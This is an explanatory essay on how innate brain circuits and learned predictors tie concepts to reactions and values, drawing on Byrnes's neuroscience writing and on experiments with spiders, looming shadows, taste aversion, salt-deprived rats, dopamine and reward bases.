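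Some detectors respond more strongly to a fake than to the real thing. The biologist Niko Tinbergen studied birds that preferred to sit on an artificial egg much larger than their own. This might happen if the bird's response simply increases with the size of the egg. Natural eggs come in a limited range of sizes, so natural selection would not have favoured an upper limit. But exaggeration doesn't always strengthen a response. Mice respond most strongly to a looming disc when it grows at a middling speed, and less strongly when it grows ten times faster.

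Cuckoos exploit the detectors of other birds. A reed warbler will keep feeding a cuckoo chick that has grown much bigger than itself, apparently because the chick's gaping mouth and begging calls are enough to trigger feeding. Other errors occur when a new object happens to match an old pattern. Male jewel beetles in Australia have tried to mate with brown beer bottles, whose colour and dimpled surface resemble those of a female.

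People make such objects deliberately. An artificial sweetener tastes sweet but supplies little or no energy, so a circuit that treats sweetness as a sign of sugar will respond to it anyway. Peanut butter does contain a lot of energy, so it isn't a false positive in the same sense, but it quietened the AgRP neurons even in mice that had no need of food. It also prevented those neurons from responding to chow afterwards, whereas chow only partly reduced their response to peanut butter.

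Attachment to an AI companion is harder to classify. A synthetic voice or an animated face might activate innate detectors for human voices and faces. Text alone can't activate those detectors, because nobody is born able to read, so attachment to a text-only companion must depend on what the person has learned about conversation, affection and other people. Attachment to an AI companion therefore doesn't by itself show that an innate detector has responded to the wrong thing. A more informative test would be to give people the same conversations with and without a voice and compare how attached they became.

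A person can know that a spider is harmless and still flinch when it moves. That knowledge is part of the world model, but the detector works directly on signals from the eyes and doesn't learn from the person's conclusions about what they mean, so better understanding doesn't correct its errors. An animal may still learn to suppress the response, and Zhao and colleagues' work shows that the cortex can strengthen or weaken the signal. But neither change would enable the detector to distinguish a harmless spider from a dangerous one.

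The same limitation causes a very common kind of false negative. If someone tells you there is a large spider on the wall behind you, the innate detector doesn't respond, because your eyes receive no pattern of legs or movement. Yet you feel jittery before you turn round.

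## How a learned predictor ties a concept to an innate reaction

Byrnes attributes the jitters to a *learned predictor*, a circuit that learns within a lifetime to anticipate one innate signal. *Neuroscience of human social instincts* describes the predictor as taking two inputs and producing a prediction. One input is the *context*, which is whatever concepts are currently active in the cortex. The other is the *supervisor*, the innate signal itself, which serves as the correct answer.

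Suppose a child sees a spider run across the basement floor for the first time. A detector in the brainstem responds to the moving legs and triggers arousal. By then the child's cortex is representing a small animal with eight legs in a basement, and the predictor receives these concepts as context. Its output is low because it has learned nothing yet, while the arousal is high. The difference is an error, which strengthens the predictor's connections from the active concepts. After a few encounters, those concepts raise the output by themselves. If the child has learned the word "spider", hearing it will activate the concept and raise the prediction even with no spider in sight.

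This is the indirect route that Turner's argument left open. The predictor only needs connections from a large part of the cortex, and whichever cells tend to be active at the right moments will gain influence over it. Genes must determine which innate signal the predictor receives, but they also determine the position of the circuit that sends it.

### Acting on the prediction

A prediction of arousal can make someone jittery only if it affects the body. Byrnes proposes that innate circuits can respond to the prediction as if the detector had fired. He calls this "defer-to-predictor mode" and compares it to a self-fulfilling prophecy, because predicting arousal then causes it. This lets the body prepare before the spider comes into view.

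If the arousal caused by a prediction counted as evidence that the prediction was correct, the prediction would seem right every time, and a mistaken fear would never fade. So the innate circuits must be able to override the predictor when they have independent information, for instance when you turn round and see that the wall is bare.

The same arrangement can attach a fear to an earlier cue. If your brother always grins before telling you there is a spider behind you, the arousal that follows his warning can train the predictor to respond to the grin. Byrnes calls the predictor and the innate circuit together a "long-term predictor".

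### How coinciding concepts share the credit

Psychologists often describe this kind of learning with the Rescorla–Wagner rule. Each concept has a *weight*, the strength of its connection to the predictor, and at any moment the concept is either active (1) or inactive (0). The rule has two parts:

- Prediction = the sum of the weights of all active concepts.
- Change in the weight of each active concept = learning rate × (signal − prediction).

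The weights of inactive concepts stay the same. Byrnes doesn't commit himself to this exact rule, but he describes the same subtraction.

Suppose "spider" and "basement" are both active whenever the child meets a spider. The signal is 1, the learning rate is 0.25, and both weights start at 0.

| Encounter | Prediction | Signal − prediction | Each weight afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.25 |
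| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.375 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.4375 |
| 4 | 0.875 | 0.125 | 0.46875 |

Each weight approaches 0.5, where the two concepts together predict the full signal and learning stops. But the basement alone now produces a prediction of about 0.5, so the child has become somewhat afraid of an empty basement.

Later experience can correct this if the two concepts sometimes occur separately. On a visit to the basement without a spider, the prediction is 0.5. If the innate circuits overrule it, the signal is 0, and the weight of "basement" falls by 0.125 to 0.375. A spider in the garden raises the weight of "spider" from 0.5 to 0.625. If the two concepts never occur separately, the rule cannot distinguish the one that matters.

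The order of events also matters. Suppose the child had met many spiders elsewhere, and "spider" had reached a weight of 1 before the child saw one in the basement. The prediction would already be 1, the error would be 0, and "basement" would gain no weight. Psychologists call this *blocking*. If two children met the same spiders in the same basement, a child who already feared spiders would not learn to fear the basement, but a child who had never met one could.

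### Keeping a daydream out of it

The rule adjusts the weight of every active concept, including irrelevant ones. Byrnes imagines daydreaming about Taylor Swift when a spider appears at the edge of his vision. The "Taylor Swift" concept is active and the signal is 1, so the concept's weight would rise by 0.25, and he would start to feel alarmed at the thought of her.

Byrnes proposes that the steering subsystem prevents this by controlling attention. The spider detector triggers an *orienting reflex*, which turns the eyes, head and body towards the spider. He thinks the reflex also forces the cortex to attend to that part of the scene. You can imagine a singer's new dress while your eyes point at a swamp, but not while you attend to the swamp. The daydream therefore stops, its concept goes from 1 to 0, and its weight doesn't change when the predictor learns.

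The steering subsystem could also vary the learning rate. Byrnes suggests that the rate drops to zero while a person is imagining or remembering something. The thought of a spider can still make you jittery, because the predictor keeps producing output, but its weights don't change. A rate of exactly zero seems too low, though. In some treatments for anxiety, patients imagine what they fear, and these treatments could hardly work if patients learned nothing from doing so.

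Byrnes is less confident about these controls than about the predictor itself, although the May 2026 revision of *Neuroscience of human social instincts* still relies on both. He warns against testing the idea by introspection, because people rarely notice a shift of attention that lasts a fraction of a second.

### A shadow and a tone

Most research on fear learning uses electric shocks. An animal hears a tone and receives a shock, and after several pairings it freezes at the tone alone. Han, Suh and Han (2025), in *A top-down insular cortex circuit crucial for non-nociceptive fear learning*, used a looming shadow instead. This is much closer to the spider example, because the mouse reacts to the shadow even though it causes no pain.

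Eleven mice heard the tone and saw the shadow together five times, while another ten experienced them separately. When the researchers later played the tone in a different box, only the first group froze. One or two pairings were not enough to produce this fear.

Both groups also froze when they returned to the original box, much as the child fears the basement. The rule predicts that the box would frighten the second group more, because none of the credit had gone to the tone. But Han and colleagues report only that freezing rose in both groups.

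The learning depended on CGRP neurons, brainstem cells named after a molecule they produce. They lie in the parabrachial nucleus and send signals to the amygdala. They became active when the shadow appeared, and after training they also responded to the tone, but only in mice that had experienced the two together. The researchers disabled these neurons with a toxin in ten mice and compared these mice with 13 others. The ten still froze at the shadow but didn't learn to fear the tone. So the signal that trains the predictor can be separate from the innate reaction. *Ingestion-activated CGRP neurons control learning but not satiety* describes a similar separation in feeding, where mice needed these neurons to learn about a taste but ate just as much without them.

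Han and colleagues also silenced the neurons during the later test, in mice that had already learned, and these mice froze less at the tone. A learned cue therefore seems to act partly through the same brainstem cells that supplied the signal during training. This is close to what Byrnes means by innate circuits acting on a prediction.

Another of their results fits Byrnes's account less well. The CGRP neurons received signals about the shadow from the posterior insula, a part of the cortex associated with pain and unpleasant states. Mice needed this connection to learn from the shadow, but not from shocks. The insula may have been passing on something the brainstem had already detected, but even then, an area that Byrnes assigns to the learning subsystem was helping to supply the correct answer.

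This experiment also can't show whether the brain subtracts the prediction from the signal. Five pairings with one tone would give the same result if every concept active during the signal gained weight regardless of the prediction. Blocking is a better test, because it happens only if the existing prediction affects what the animal learns next.

### Snakes but not flowers

*Observational Conditioning of Fear to Fear-Relevant Versus Fear-Irrelevant Stimuli in Rhesus Monkeys* (Cook and Mineka, 1989) found that monkeys learn to fear snakes more readily than flowers. The rule doesn't predict this difference, because it treats all concepts alike.

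Their monkeys had grown up in a laboratory and had never seen a snake. Such monkeys start with little fear of snakes. PsychTable's *Wariness Around Snakes*, an entry in an online catalogue of proposed psychological adaptations, summarises a comparison of ten wild-reared and ten laboratory-reared monkeys. Most of the wild-reared ones were considerably afraid of real and toy snakes, while most of the laboratory-reared ones reacted only mildly.

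Cook and Mineka filmed monkeys reacting fearfully to a live snake and a very large toy one. They then edited the film so that the same reactions appeared to be directed at either a smaller toy snake or artificial flowers. Each of 22 observer monkeys watched one version in 12 sessions over three to four weeks. Afterwards the researchers placed food behind toy snakes or flowers and timed how long each observer took to reach for it. Monkeys that had watched the snake version hesitated and showed signs of distress. Those that had watched the flower version reached over the flowers as quickly as they reached over wooden blocks. In a second experiment, with 20 monkeys, observers learned to fear a toy crocodile but not a toy rabbit.

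The observers had suffered no harm, so the correct answer must have come from watching another monkey's fear. Mineka and Cook tested this in a related study. All the observers were distressed the first time they watched a frightened monkey, whether or not they could see the snake. Only those that could see it kept reacting in later sessions. This would make sense if another monkey's fear triggers an innate signal that soon weakens with repetition, while the learned fear of the snake persists. People learn this way too. *Generalization of socially transmitted and instructed avoidance* describes volunteers who learned a fear by watching a film of someone else receiving shocks.

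The difference between snakes and flowers seems to be specific to fear. In a companion experiment, monkeys learned to use the flowers in a video as a cue for food about as quickly as they learned to use the snakes. If the flowers were just harder to notice, they should have been harder to learn in that task too. The researchers couldn't check whether the observers had looked at the snakes more than the flowers, because they had no clear view of the observers during the videos.

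If the concept "snake" has no fixed place in the cortex, genes can't give it a higher learning rate, but they could build a weak innate detector for long, winding shapes. Its output might reach the fear predictor as an extra input, or add a little to the signal whenever another monkey is afraid. Cook and Mineka considered whether monkeys are instead born with a complete memory of what a snake looks like, or respond to features such as sliminess and sudden movement. The toys were neither slimy nor moving, which counts against the second explanation, but Cook and Mineka didn't think their results clearly supported the first. A detector for shape alone would require neither a complete innate memory nor sliminess or movement, though these experiments didn't show that the monkeys had one.

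### Illness that arrives late

Food poisoning is difficult for the rule because the flavour is gone by the time the illness begins. An animal that learned only from the concepts active at that moment would blame whatever it was doing when it started to feel sick.

In *A neural mechanism for learning from delayed postingestive feedback*, Zimmerman, Bolkan and colleagues (2025) gave mice a sweet grape drink. Thirty minutes later they injected the mice with lithium chloride, which made them ill. When tested two days later, mice that had never tasted the drink before the day of the injection avoided it, while mice that had drunk it on four earlier days still preferred it to water.

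The researchers recorded from individual neurons in the central amygdala to find out how the brain links a flavour to an illness that comes later. The new flavour activated 34 per cent of these neurons, while water activated 11 per cent. The neurons that responded to the flavour became less active once the mice had finished drinking, rather than staying active until the illness came. They became active again when the mice fell ill.

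The CGRP neurons caused this. Stimulating them 30 minutes after healthy mice tried a new drink was enough to make the mice avoid it. In mice without these neurons, illness no longer selectively reactivated the flavour neurons, and the mice learned less well. The flavour neurons that responded most strongly to CGRP stimulation also responded more strongly to the flavour in the later test.

In the rule, the illness signal switches "grape" back to 1 just as the predictor learns. Byrnes's forced attention would do something similar by switching a daydream to 0. Zimmerman and colleagues showed that an innate signal can influence which representations are active when the brain learns from it, though they didn't test Byrnes's idea about attention.

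Their results also support a variable learning rate. After four harmless days, the weight linking the familiar drink to illness should be about 0, the same as for a new drink. With a fixed learning rate, illness should raise both weights equally, but the mice learned to avoid only the new drink. Zimmerman and colleagues found that new flavours increased the activity of an enzyme called PKA in the central amygdala for tens of seconds, while familiar ones had little effect. They suggest that the enzyme makes flavour neurons more responsive to a later illness signal, but haven't shown this. They also leave open how well the brain picks out one new flavour when an animal has recently tasted several.

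### Learning that a shadow is harmless

If arousal is always the correct answer for the predictor, false alarms should strengthen a fear. Every harmless shadow triggers arousal, which would seem to confirm that shadows are frightening.

Mice can learn to ignore a looming shadow, although they often keep running from it through many repetitions if they have a shelter. In *Overwriting an instinct*, Mederos, Blakely and colleagues (2025) sped up the learning by blocking the shelter with a barrier and showing the mice shadows of increasing contrast. After the researchers removed the barrier, the mice rarely ran even from the darkest shadow.

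The mice needed visual areas of the cortex beyond the primary visual cortex to learn to ignore the shadow, but not to keep ignoring it after training. When the researchers silenced these areas during training, the mice still ran from the shadow afterwards. These mice had seen the shadow as many times as the others, so fatigue in the escape circuit can't explain why the others stopped running. When the researchers silenced the same areas only after training, the mice continued to ignore the shadow.

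The lasting change seems to be in the ventrolateral geniculate nucleus (vLGN), a small area beside the thalamus that can inhibit the superior colliculus. Fratzl, Koltchev and colleagues (2021, *Flexible inhibitory control of visually evoked defensive behavior*) had already found that stimulating the vLGN abolishes escape. When Mederos and colleagues silenced it in nine trained mice, the mice began running from the shadow again, then stopped as soon as the silencing ended. Silencing only the connections from the higher visual areas to the vLGN prevented mice from learning, but silencing the connections from those areas to the superior colliculus did not.

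Other brain areas may also be involved. Conway, Autore and colleagues (2025) attribute the loss of this fear to mechanisms that depend on the hippocampus (*Extinction and subsequent updating of innate fear responses*). Mederos and colleagues expect the vLGN to be part of a larger network.

Something other than arousal must have served as the correct answer in this experiment. It may have been the absence of an attack, but the experiment doesn't identify the signal. The result also tests Byrnes's division of the brain, because the lasting change was outside the main areas of his learning subsystem. He allows steering circuits a few adjustable quantities, and how strongly the vLGN suppresses escape could be one of them. If the vLGN stored detailed knowledge of which shadows are safe in which places, his division would be harder to defend.

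### Where the predictors might be

The mouse experiments establish parts of the pathway. CGRP neurons carry signals of danger and illness and connect directly to the central amygdala, where cells respond about six milliseconds after researchers stimulate the CGRP neurons. It is less clear how necessary each part of the amygdala is. According to *Gene Network Analysis in Amygdala following Taste Aversion Learning in Rats*, studies of brain damage support a prominent role for the basolateral amygdala in taste aversion but have produced conflicting results for the central amygdala, where Zimmerman and colleagues made their recordings.

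Byrnes makes a more specific guess. He thinks most of these predictors are small clusters of medium spiny neurons, the main cell type of the striatum, somewhere in the amygdala, the lateral septum or the nucleus accumbens. The correct answer would probably reach them through dopamine neurons at the edge of the ventral tegmental area, a midbrain region better known for its part in reward prediction error. He suggests that acetylcholine may help control attention and the learning rate, but says he doesn't know the details.

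The findings on taste aversion match only some of this. Zimmerman and colleagues think CGRP neurons reactivate the flavour neurons directly by releasing glutamate, which would not require dopamine as an intermediate step, though dopamine could still contribute to learning. They also found that the lateral septum affects taste learning, but it may help to mark a flavour as safe rather than predict illness. It responded most strongly to familiar flavours, and activating it while mice drank a new flavour prevented them from learning to avoid that flavour.

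### The limits of the correct answer

A predictor can learn only from correct answers that innate circuits can supply. This makes Turner's question about cheating hard to answer, because lies have no fixed look or sound. If innate circuits can't recognise any lies, a better world model won't help the predictor.

The predictor can respond to a spider behind you, or to a motionless one that the detector misses, because it has access to everything the cortex has worked out. It is much worse at correcting the detector's false positives. When a spider that you know to be harmless runs past, the signal is still 1. The concept "harmless" is active at the same time, but it gains no negative weight, because arousal did occur. More training of this kind makes the predictor match the detector more closely, including on harmless spiders.

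Even a detector that never made a mistake would not fully determine which concept becomes tied to the reaction. If a child has only met spiders when their mother was present, "spider" and "the thing that makes my mother scream" may both predict arousal perfectly. Which concept gains the weight depends on what else the child has learned and which events happened to coincide.

Still, an animal can learn a lot from a crude signal if it comes from other animals. The observer monkeys needed only an innate response to another monkey's fear to learn about a danger that had never harmed them. One of the frightened monkeys in Cook and Mineka's films had grown up in the laboratory and learned its fear of snakes by watching another monkey in an earlier experiment, so fear can pass from one animal to the next without any of the learners being bitten.

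Arousal alone also doesn't determine what a person will do about the spider. Someone who feels jittery at the word may leave the basement or fetch a glass and a piece of card to catch the spider.

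## How learned things acquire value and become goals

In Byrnes's account, when a person sees a spider, the cortex produces a thought such as "I'll fetch a glass", and the person acts on it if its value is high enough. A glass has no innate appeal, so its value must come from experience. A banknote is a clearer example, because hungry people will work for one even though they can't eat it.

### How value passes from food to money

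*Temporal-difference learning* is the best-known account of how things that lead to food acquire value. The brain stores one number for each situation, its value, and corrects that number as the next situation arrives:

- Error = reward + discount × value of the next situation − value of the present situation.
- New value = old value + learning rate × error.

The discount is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less than immediate ones. The error, called a *reward prediction error*, is positive when things turn out better than expected and negative when they turn out worse.

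Only an innate signal could correct the predictor that learned about spiders. Here the correction also includes the learned value of the next situation, so value can spread to things that no innate circuit responds to.

Suppose someone takes a banknote to a shop and gets food worth 1. The learning rate is 0.5, the discount factor is 0.9, and the values of the note and the shop both start at 0. Each visit updates the note's value before the shop's.

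| Visit | Error for the note | Value of the note | Error for the shop | Value of the shop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0 | 0 | 1 − 0 = 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.9 × 0.5 − 0 = 0.45 | 0.225 | 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.9 × 0.75 − 0.225 = 0.45 | 0.45 | 1 − 0.75 = 0.25 | 0.875 |

The note gains no value on the first visit because the shop has none yet. With further visits, the shop's value approaches 1 and the note's approaches 0.9. The value of a payslip that always led to the note would approach 0.81.

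Actions can gain value in the same way. *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment* (Byrnes, 2024) gives the example of walking to a shelf to get a piece of candy. The walk itself has no appeal at first, but the thought of it includes the candy, so the whole thought has enough value to act on. At this stage the candy is a goal and the walk is a way of reaching it. After many repetitions the walk acquires value too, and Byrnes may walk to the shelf without thinking about candy.

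### Does dopamine carry the error?

In 1997 Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague argued that dopamine neurons signal the reward prediction error. They drew on recordings from monkeys that received juice shortly after a cue. Before training, the neurons fired when the juice arrived. After training, they fired at the cue instead, and if no juice came, their firing dropped at the moment it was due. The prediction error follows the same pattern after training. An unexpected cue raises the expected reward, so the error is positive. Juice that arrives as expected produces no error, and missing juice produces a negative one.

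In *Reward Bases*, Millidge, Song and colleagues (2024) call this the dominant theory of dopamine's role in learning. They note that dopamine also changes the connections from the cortex to the striatum in the direction the theory predicts.

Jeong and colleagues challenged the theory in 2022, proposing that animals learn by looking back from a reward rather than ahead from a cue. In their model, ANCCR, a reward triggers learning about which earlier events tend to precede rewards. *Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity* explains that dopamine in this model signals a likely cause of reward, not an error in predicting it. The model's memory of earlier events fades more slowly when rewards are further apart.

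Burke, Taylor and colleagues, including Jeong, tested how the spacing of rewards affects learning in *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* (2026). Thirsty mice heard a brief tone before each drop of sugar water. Nineteen mice waited one minute between a reward and the next tone, and another 19 waited ten minutes. With about an hour of daily training, the first group had 50 pairings a day and the second had six.

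The first group needed an average of 94 pairings, excluding two mice that never learned, before they began licking at the tone. The second group needed only 8.8, so both groups took about the same total time. In the smaller number of mice whose dopamine was measured, dopamine responses to the tone appeared after about 36 pairings in the first group and 3.6 in the second. Learning scaled the same way with electric shocks: when the shocks were three times as far apart, mice learned to fear the cue in a third as many pairings.

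In the banknote example, only the number of visits matters, because the learning rate is always 0.5. If the mouse result applied to shopping, someone who went a tenth as often would learn about ten times as much from each visit. Temporal-difference learning could fit this result if its learning rate rose with the time between rewards, but such a rise doesn't follow from the theory.

Other evidence favours models that look ahead from cue to reward. An animal that has learned to expect a reward after a cue responds less to the cue if extra rewards start arriving without it. Qian and colleagues found that the response weakened more when the extra rewards came without any cue than when a different cue preceded them. A model that looks back from each reward has difficulty explaining this, because the original cue was absent before the extra rewards in both cases. *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated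 retrospective learning* argues that such a model can still explain the result, because animals may come to treat the two cues as equivalent. In that case, extra rewards that follow the second cue also count as following the original one, which protects the original association.

Qü, Tai and colleagues (2025) report in *Nucleus accumbens dopamine release reflects Bayesian inference during instrumental learning* that dopamine in part of the striatum reflects Bayesian inference, the weighing of new evidence against earlier beliefs. If so, the signal is more sophisticated than the banknote example suggests, but this alone would not show whether animals look ahead or back.

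In both accounts, a banknote gains value because food followed it, and no gene has to identify it. The accounts disagree about how fast this happens and what the dopamine signal means, but that matters less for the grounding problem. However, the value of food also depends on how hungry the person is, and the rule that assigns value to the banknote does not include hunger.

### Rats that suddenly wanted salt

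Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, tested whether a new bodily need could change the appeal of a learned cue before the animal could learn from experiencing that need. They used 12 rats that had never been short of salt. A metal lever came out of the wall with a distinctive sound, and then a tube delivered water about three times as salty as the sea directly into the rat's mouth. Sugar water followed a lever on the opposite wall that had a different sound, and nothing followed a third lever.

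The rats learned to turn away from the salt lever, and some pressed themselves against the far wall. The rats approached the sugar lever and nibbled it. After at least 50 pairings, the researchers injected the rats with two drugs that imitate the effects of severe salt deficiency, and tested them the next day.

In the first part of the test, the levers appeared but no liquid followed. The rats approached the salt lever the first time it appeared, and within seconds they sniffed, grasped and nibbled it. They pressed it more than ten times as often as on any previous day, although pressing had never had any effect. Their behaviour towards the sugar lever did not change, and they continued to ignore the third lever, so the drugs had not made them more interested in levers in general.

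The researchers did not give the rats salt water again until later that day. The rats now reacted to it mostly with signs of pleasure. After they recovered from the deficiency, the salt lever lost some of its appeal, even though they had not tasted the very salty water since the day of the test.

### Why one stored value is not enough

Suppose training had given the salt lever a value of −1. Temporal-difference learning can change this value only through further experience, so when the salt-deprived rat first sees the lever, the lever's value is still −1 and the rat should avoid it. When the lever then appears without salt, the reward is 0 and the error is 0 − (−1) = 1, so the value rises to −0.5 if the learning rate is 0.5. More presentations without salt would bring the value closer to 0 but never above it. If the rats learned only this way, they would have gone from avoiding the lever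 to ignoring it.

Another possibility is to treat "lever while short of salt" as a separate situation with its own value. But the rats had never been in that situation, so they couldn't have learned its value from experience. To get around this, Byrnes suggests that the rats may occasionally have been slightly short of salt while eating slightly salty feed, and learned that salty things are good at such times. He doesn't think this is the most likely explanation, but says someone should check it.

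Robinson and Berridge describe the change with a formula from *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*. The formula adds the natural logarithm of a number representing the body's state to the learned reward. In the normal state the number is 1 and its logarithm is 0, so a learned reward of −1 stays at −1. If salt deficiency raised the number to 7.4, its logarithm would be about 2 and the reward would become +1. But adding 2 for every lever would make the third lever attractive as well. The boost must apply only to cues for salt, so the brain must have stored that this lever means salt, as well as how bad it was. Robinson and Berridge accept this, and think the rats used a memory of the salty taste.

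### A separate prediction for each need

Millidge and colleagues propose that the brain learns several values for each situation, one for each type of reward, or *reward basis*. For example, the salt value estimates how much salt is coming, whether or not salt is currently good for the animal. Each value has its own prediction error and changes by the usual rule. When the animal has to act, its brain multiplies each value by a weight for the current need and adds up the results.

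If the needs never changed, this would give the same total as ordinary temporal-difference learning. But in the salt experiment, the need for salt changed. Suppose the salt lever has a salt value of 1, the weight for salt is −1 in a healthy rat and +1 in a salt-deprived one, and the weight for sugar is always 1.

| Lever | Salt value | Sugar value | Total for a healthy rat | Total for a deprived rat |
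|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salt | 1 | 0 | −1 | +1 |
| Sugar | 0 | 1 | +1 | +1 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The total for the salt lever changes without another trial, and the other two totals stay the same, as they should. If the weight did not fully return to −1 after the rats recovered, the lever would lose only part of its appeal, as Robinson and Berridge found.

Millidge and colleagues suggest that the weight could depend on the difference between the body's ideal and actual amounts of salt. The hypothalamus could calculate this difference with an innate circuit, even in an animal that had never lacked salt. Genes would also have to specify which taste counts as salt. The animal would learn only that a particular lever means salt is coming.

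If the brain learns this way, dopamine neurons should carry different errors for different types of reward. Millidge and colleagues looked for this in earlier recordings from 19 neurons in one monkey that was shown visual cues for various amounts of juice or banana. The correlation between the neurons' responses to the cue for the most juice and their responses to the cue for the most banana was close to zero. With a single shared error, neurons that responded strongly to one cue should also have responded strongly to the other.

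One neuron fired less than usual at the cue for the most banana, although this was the monkey's second-favourite reward. In seven of the 19 neurons, the response depended significantly on the type of reward. Most carried a mixture of the two errors, but in a simulation the network could still learn separate values from mixed signals. Millidge and colleagues call this evidence preliminary because it comes from a single animal.

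It is also unclear whether dopamine causes the change in the salt lever's appeal. In a separate group of rats, Robinson and Berridge found that seeing the lever while short of salt increased a marker of neural activity in the ventral tegmental area, which contains dopamine neurons, and in the nucleus accumbens, a part of the striatum that receives their signals. But *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* reports that blocking dopamine receptors in the nucleus accumbens had no effect on appetite for salt. Both results could be right, because consuming salt and approaching a cue for it may depend on different circuits.

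### What a banknote is worth to someone who isn't hungry

If the brain stored only one value for a banknote, that value would reflect how rewarding the food it had bought before was. With separate values for food, drink and so on, a thirsty person would value the note for the drink it could buy. The note would keep its appeal as long as the person had some need that money could meet, which may be why money attracts people so much more reliably than any particular food does.

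People discount money much more slowly than food or water, a complication that Millidge and colleagues mention. Giving each type of reward its own discount rate would allow for this difference. They also speculate that the brain can learn new types of reward during its lifetime and may have more complex ways of controlling abstract ones such as money. If so, money might become its own type of reward, as well as being valuable for what it buys.

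Praise might gain its value from food and comfort in a similar way. Millidge and colleagues cite evidence that distinct but overlapping groups of dopamine neurons respond to food and to social rewards. The overlap is consistent with this explanation, but also with an innate drive for approval, because innate and learned rewards could activate the same neurons.

### How an innate circuit could tell that salt is coming

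The hypothalamus can sense a shortage of salt, but it has no representation of the lever. *Inner Alignment in Salt-Starved Rats* (Byrnes, 2020) suggests that a learned predictor connects the two, like the one for spiders but with the taste of salt as its correct answer. After training, the sight of the lever makes the predictor signal that salt is coming. An innate rule then produces reward if the body needs salt.

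If the rule simply rewarded thoughts of salt, a rat could get reward by sitting still and daydreaming about it. After readers commented on the essay, Byrnes changed the rule so that reward depends on how the expectation of salt is changing. The rat gets some reward when it first thinks of salt and more as the thought becomes a definite plan, but a negative reward if it drops the plan.

Byrnes has since withdrawn this essay because of other mistakes, but he still uses the idea of a salt predictor in *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment*. The salt predictor's output is the same in healthy and salt-deprived rats, but the steering subsystem responds to it differently. A separate predictor estimates overall value. At the first test, it would still have rated the lever as bad, but the steering subsystem would have overridden it.

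This is close to Millidge and colleagues' proposal, but the two differ on how far ahead the salt prediction reaches. In reward bases, the salt value can pass back through many steps, as the banknote's value did. Byrnes thinks predictions of tastes and bodily reactions fade quickly with delay or distraction, while predictions of overall value reach much further.

He bases this partly on experiments by Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine. Hungry rats learned to press a lever for sugar water and pull a chain for food pellets. The researchers then tested them when they were thirsty but not hungry, with the lever and chain disconnected. Only rats that had previously drunk sugar water while thirsty pressed the lever more often than they pulled the chain. Rats evidently had to drink sugar water while thirsty to learn that it is especially good then, although the salt rats had needed no such experience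 with salt.

Timing may explain the difference. In the salt experiment, the lever was out for eight seconds and the salt arrived as soon as the lever retracted. The rats in the sugar-water experiment had to press the lever, walk to a dispenser and open a flap. At the lever, their prediction of a drink may have been too weak for thirst to affect.

The simplest version of reward bases seems to predict the wrong result here. The lever should have gained a water value during training, and thirst should have made that value count immediately. But Millidge and colleagues also describe a version in which needs affect learning, because the learning rate is multiplied by the square of the weight. This would explain why fish choose a stimulus they first encountered when hungry more often than an equally palatable one they encountered when full. Rats that weren't thirsty during training, with a weight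 near 0 for water, would learn little about the water in their drink. The salt rats would still learn about salt, because their weight for salt was −1, and its square is 1.

This probably isn't the whole explanation, since Robinson and Berridge cite experiments in which rats also failed to work out that salt had become valuable. An experience of Dickinson's fits Byrnes's view better. On holiday in Sicily, he ate watermelon in the afternoon, drank too much wine and was sick that evening. The next morning he felt thirsty and set off to find more watermelon. He felt no nausea until he was close enough to see the melons, and he gagged when he put some in his mouth. The idea of watermelon still attracted him, but the prospect of tasting it soon made him feel ill. In January 2026 Byrnes added that he had oversimplified this contrast, because some bodily predictions in people seem to extend further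 into the future.

### Could the rats have planned it?

A rat with a good world model might not need separate values. It could remember that the lever leads to salt, imagine the taste, and work out how much it would value salt in its present state. Millidge and colleagues note that other researchers have explained the result this way.

Byrnes argued in his 2020 essay that the last step is difficult because a planner can learn what is rewarding only by observing past rewards, and everything these rats had observed suggested that very salty water was horrible. A planner could avoid this problem if it could test how the brain's reward circuits would respond to imagined salt. Byrnes sees no realistic way to do this, because those circuits combine hormones, thousands of pain receptors and, he believes, calculations by millions of neurons.

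Robinson and Berridge think the rat uses what it has learned about the world to recall the salty taste, as it would in planning, but that its current need gives the taste a new value without any memory of having enjoyed it. This still requires an innate response to an expected taste, so their explanation answers Byrnes's objection only if such a response exists.

Reward bases need less knowledge of the world because they store only an estimate of how much salt to expect, not the fact that salt follows the lever. But they work only for types of reward that the brain already tracks. The successor representation, another alternative, stores how often each situation leads to each of the others. It can therefore recalculate values after any change in what is rewarding, but it needs more memory. In a simulated room with 36 positions and three types of reward, the successor representation stored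 1,296 numbers, while reward bases stored 108 and performed about as well.

Millidge and colleagues argue that something simpler than planning can handle basic needs, though they don't deny that mammals also plan. They point to fruit flies, which adjust their behaviour to bodily needs without a cortex. The flies have separate groups of dopamine neurons for sugar, water and courtship.

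## Wanting, liking, and whether brains value reward or its objects

A rat that presses a lever for sugar may be after the sugar, the pleasure of tasting it or the burst of dopamine that comes with it. Or the lever itself may attract the rat. People use the word "reward" in all of these explanations, but it can mean four different things:

- The training signal is whatever changes the brain so that the animal behaves differently next time. Dopamine may carry such a signal in the form of a prediction error.
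- Liking is the pleasure of having the sugar.
- Wanting is the pull that the sugar, or a cue for it, exerts on the animal.
- The represented outcome is the result the animal has in mind when it acts, such as sugar in the food tray.

*Dissecting components of reward* (Berridge, Robinson and Aldridge, 2009) similarly divides reward into liking, wanting and learning. Here "learning" includes both simple associations and knowledge about what leads to what.

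The answer matters for the grounding problem because it determines whether a learned concept can be a goal in its own right. If brains pursue only pleasure or the training signal, a friend or a mathematical proof is valuable only as a means of getting it, and we should expect people to give up either one for a more direct source.

### Rats that enjoy sugar but never seek it

In the 1980s most researchers thought that dopamine produced the pleasure of food and drugs. Robinson and Berridge (2024), in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, describe the experiments on rats that changed their minds. (This is Terry Robinson, not the Robinson who worked on the salt experiment.)

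The researchers needed a measure of pleasure that didn't depend on what a rat would do for food. Human babies lick their lips when they taste something sweet and gape when they taste something bitter. Apes, monkeys and rats make similar faces. So the researchers put a sweet solution directly into a rat's mouth and watched its facial reactions.

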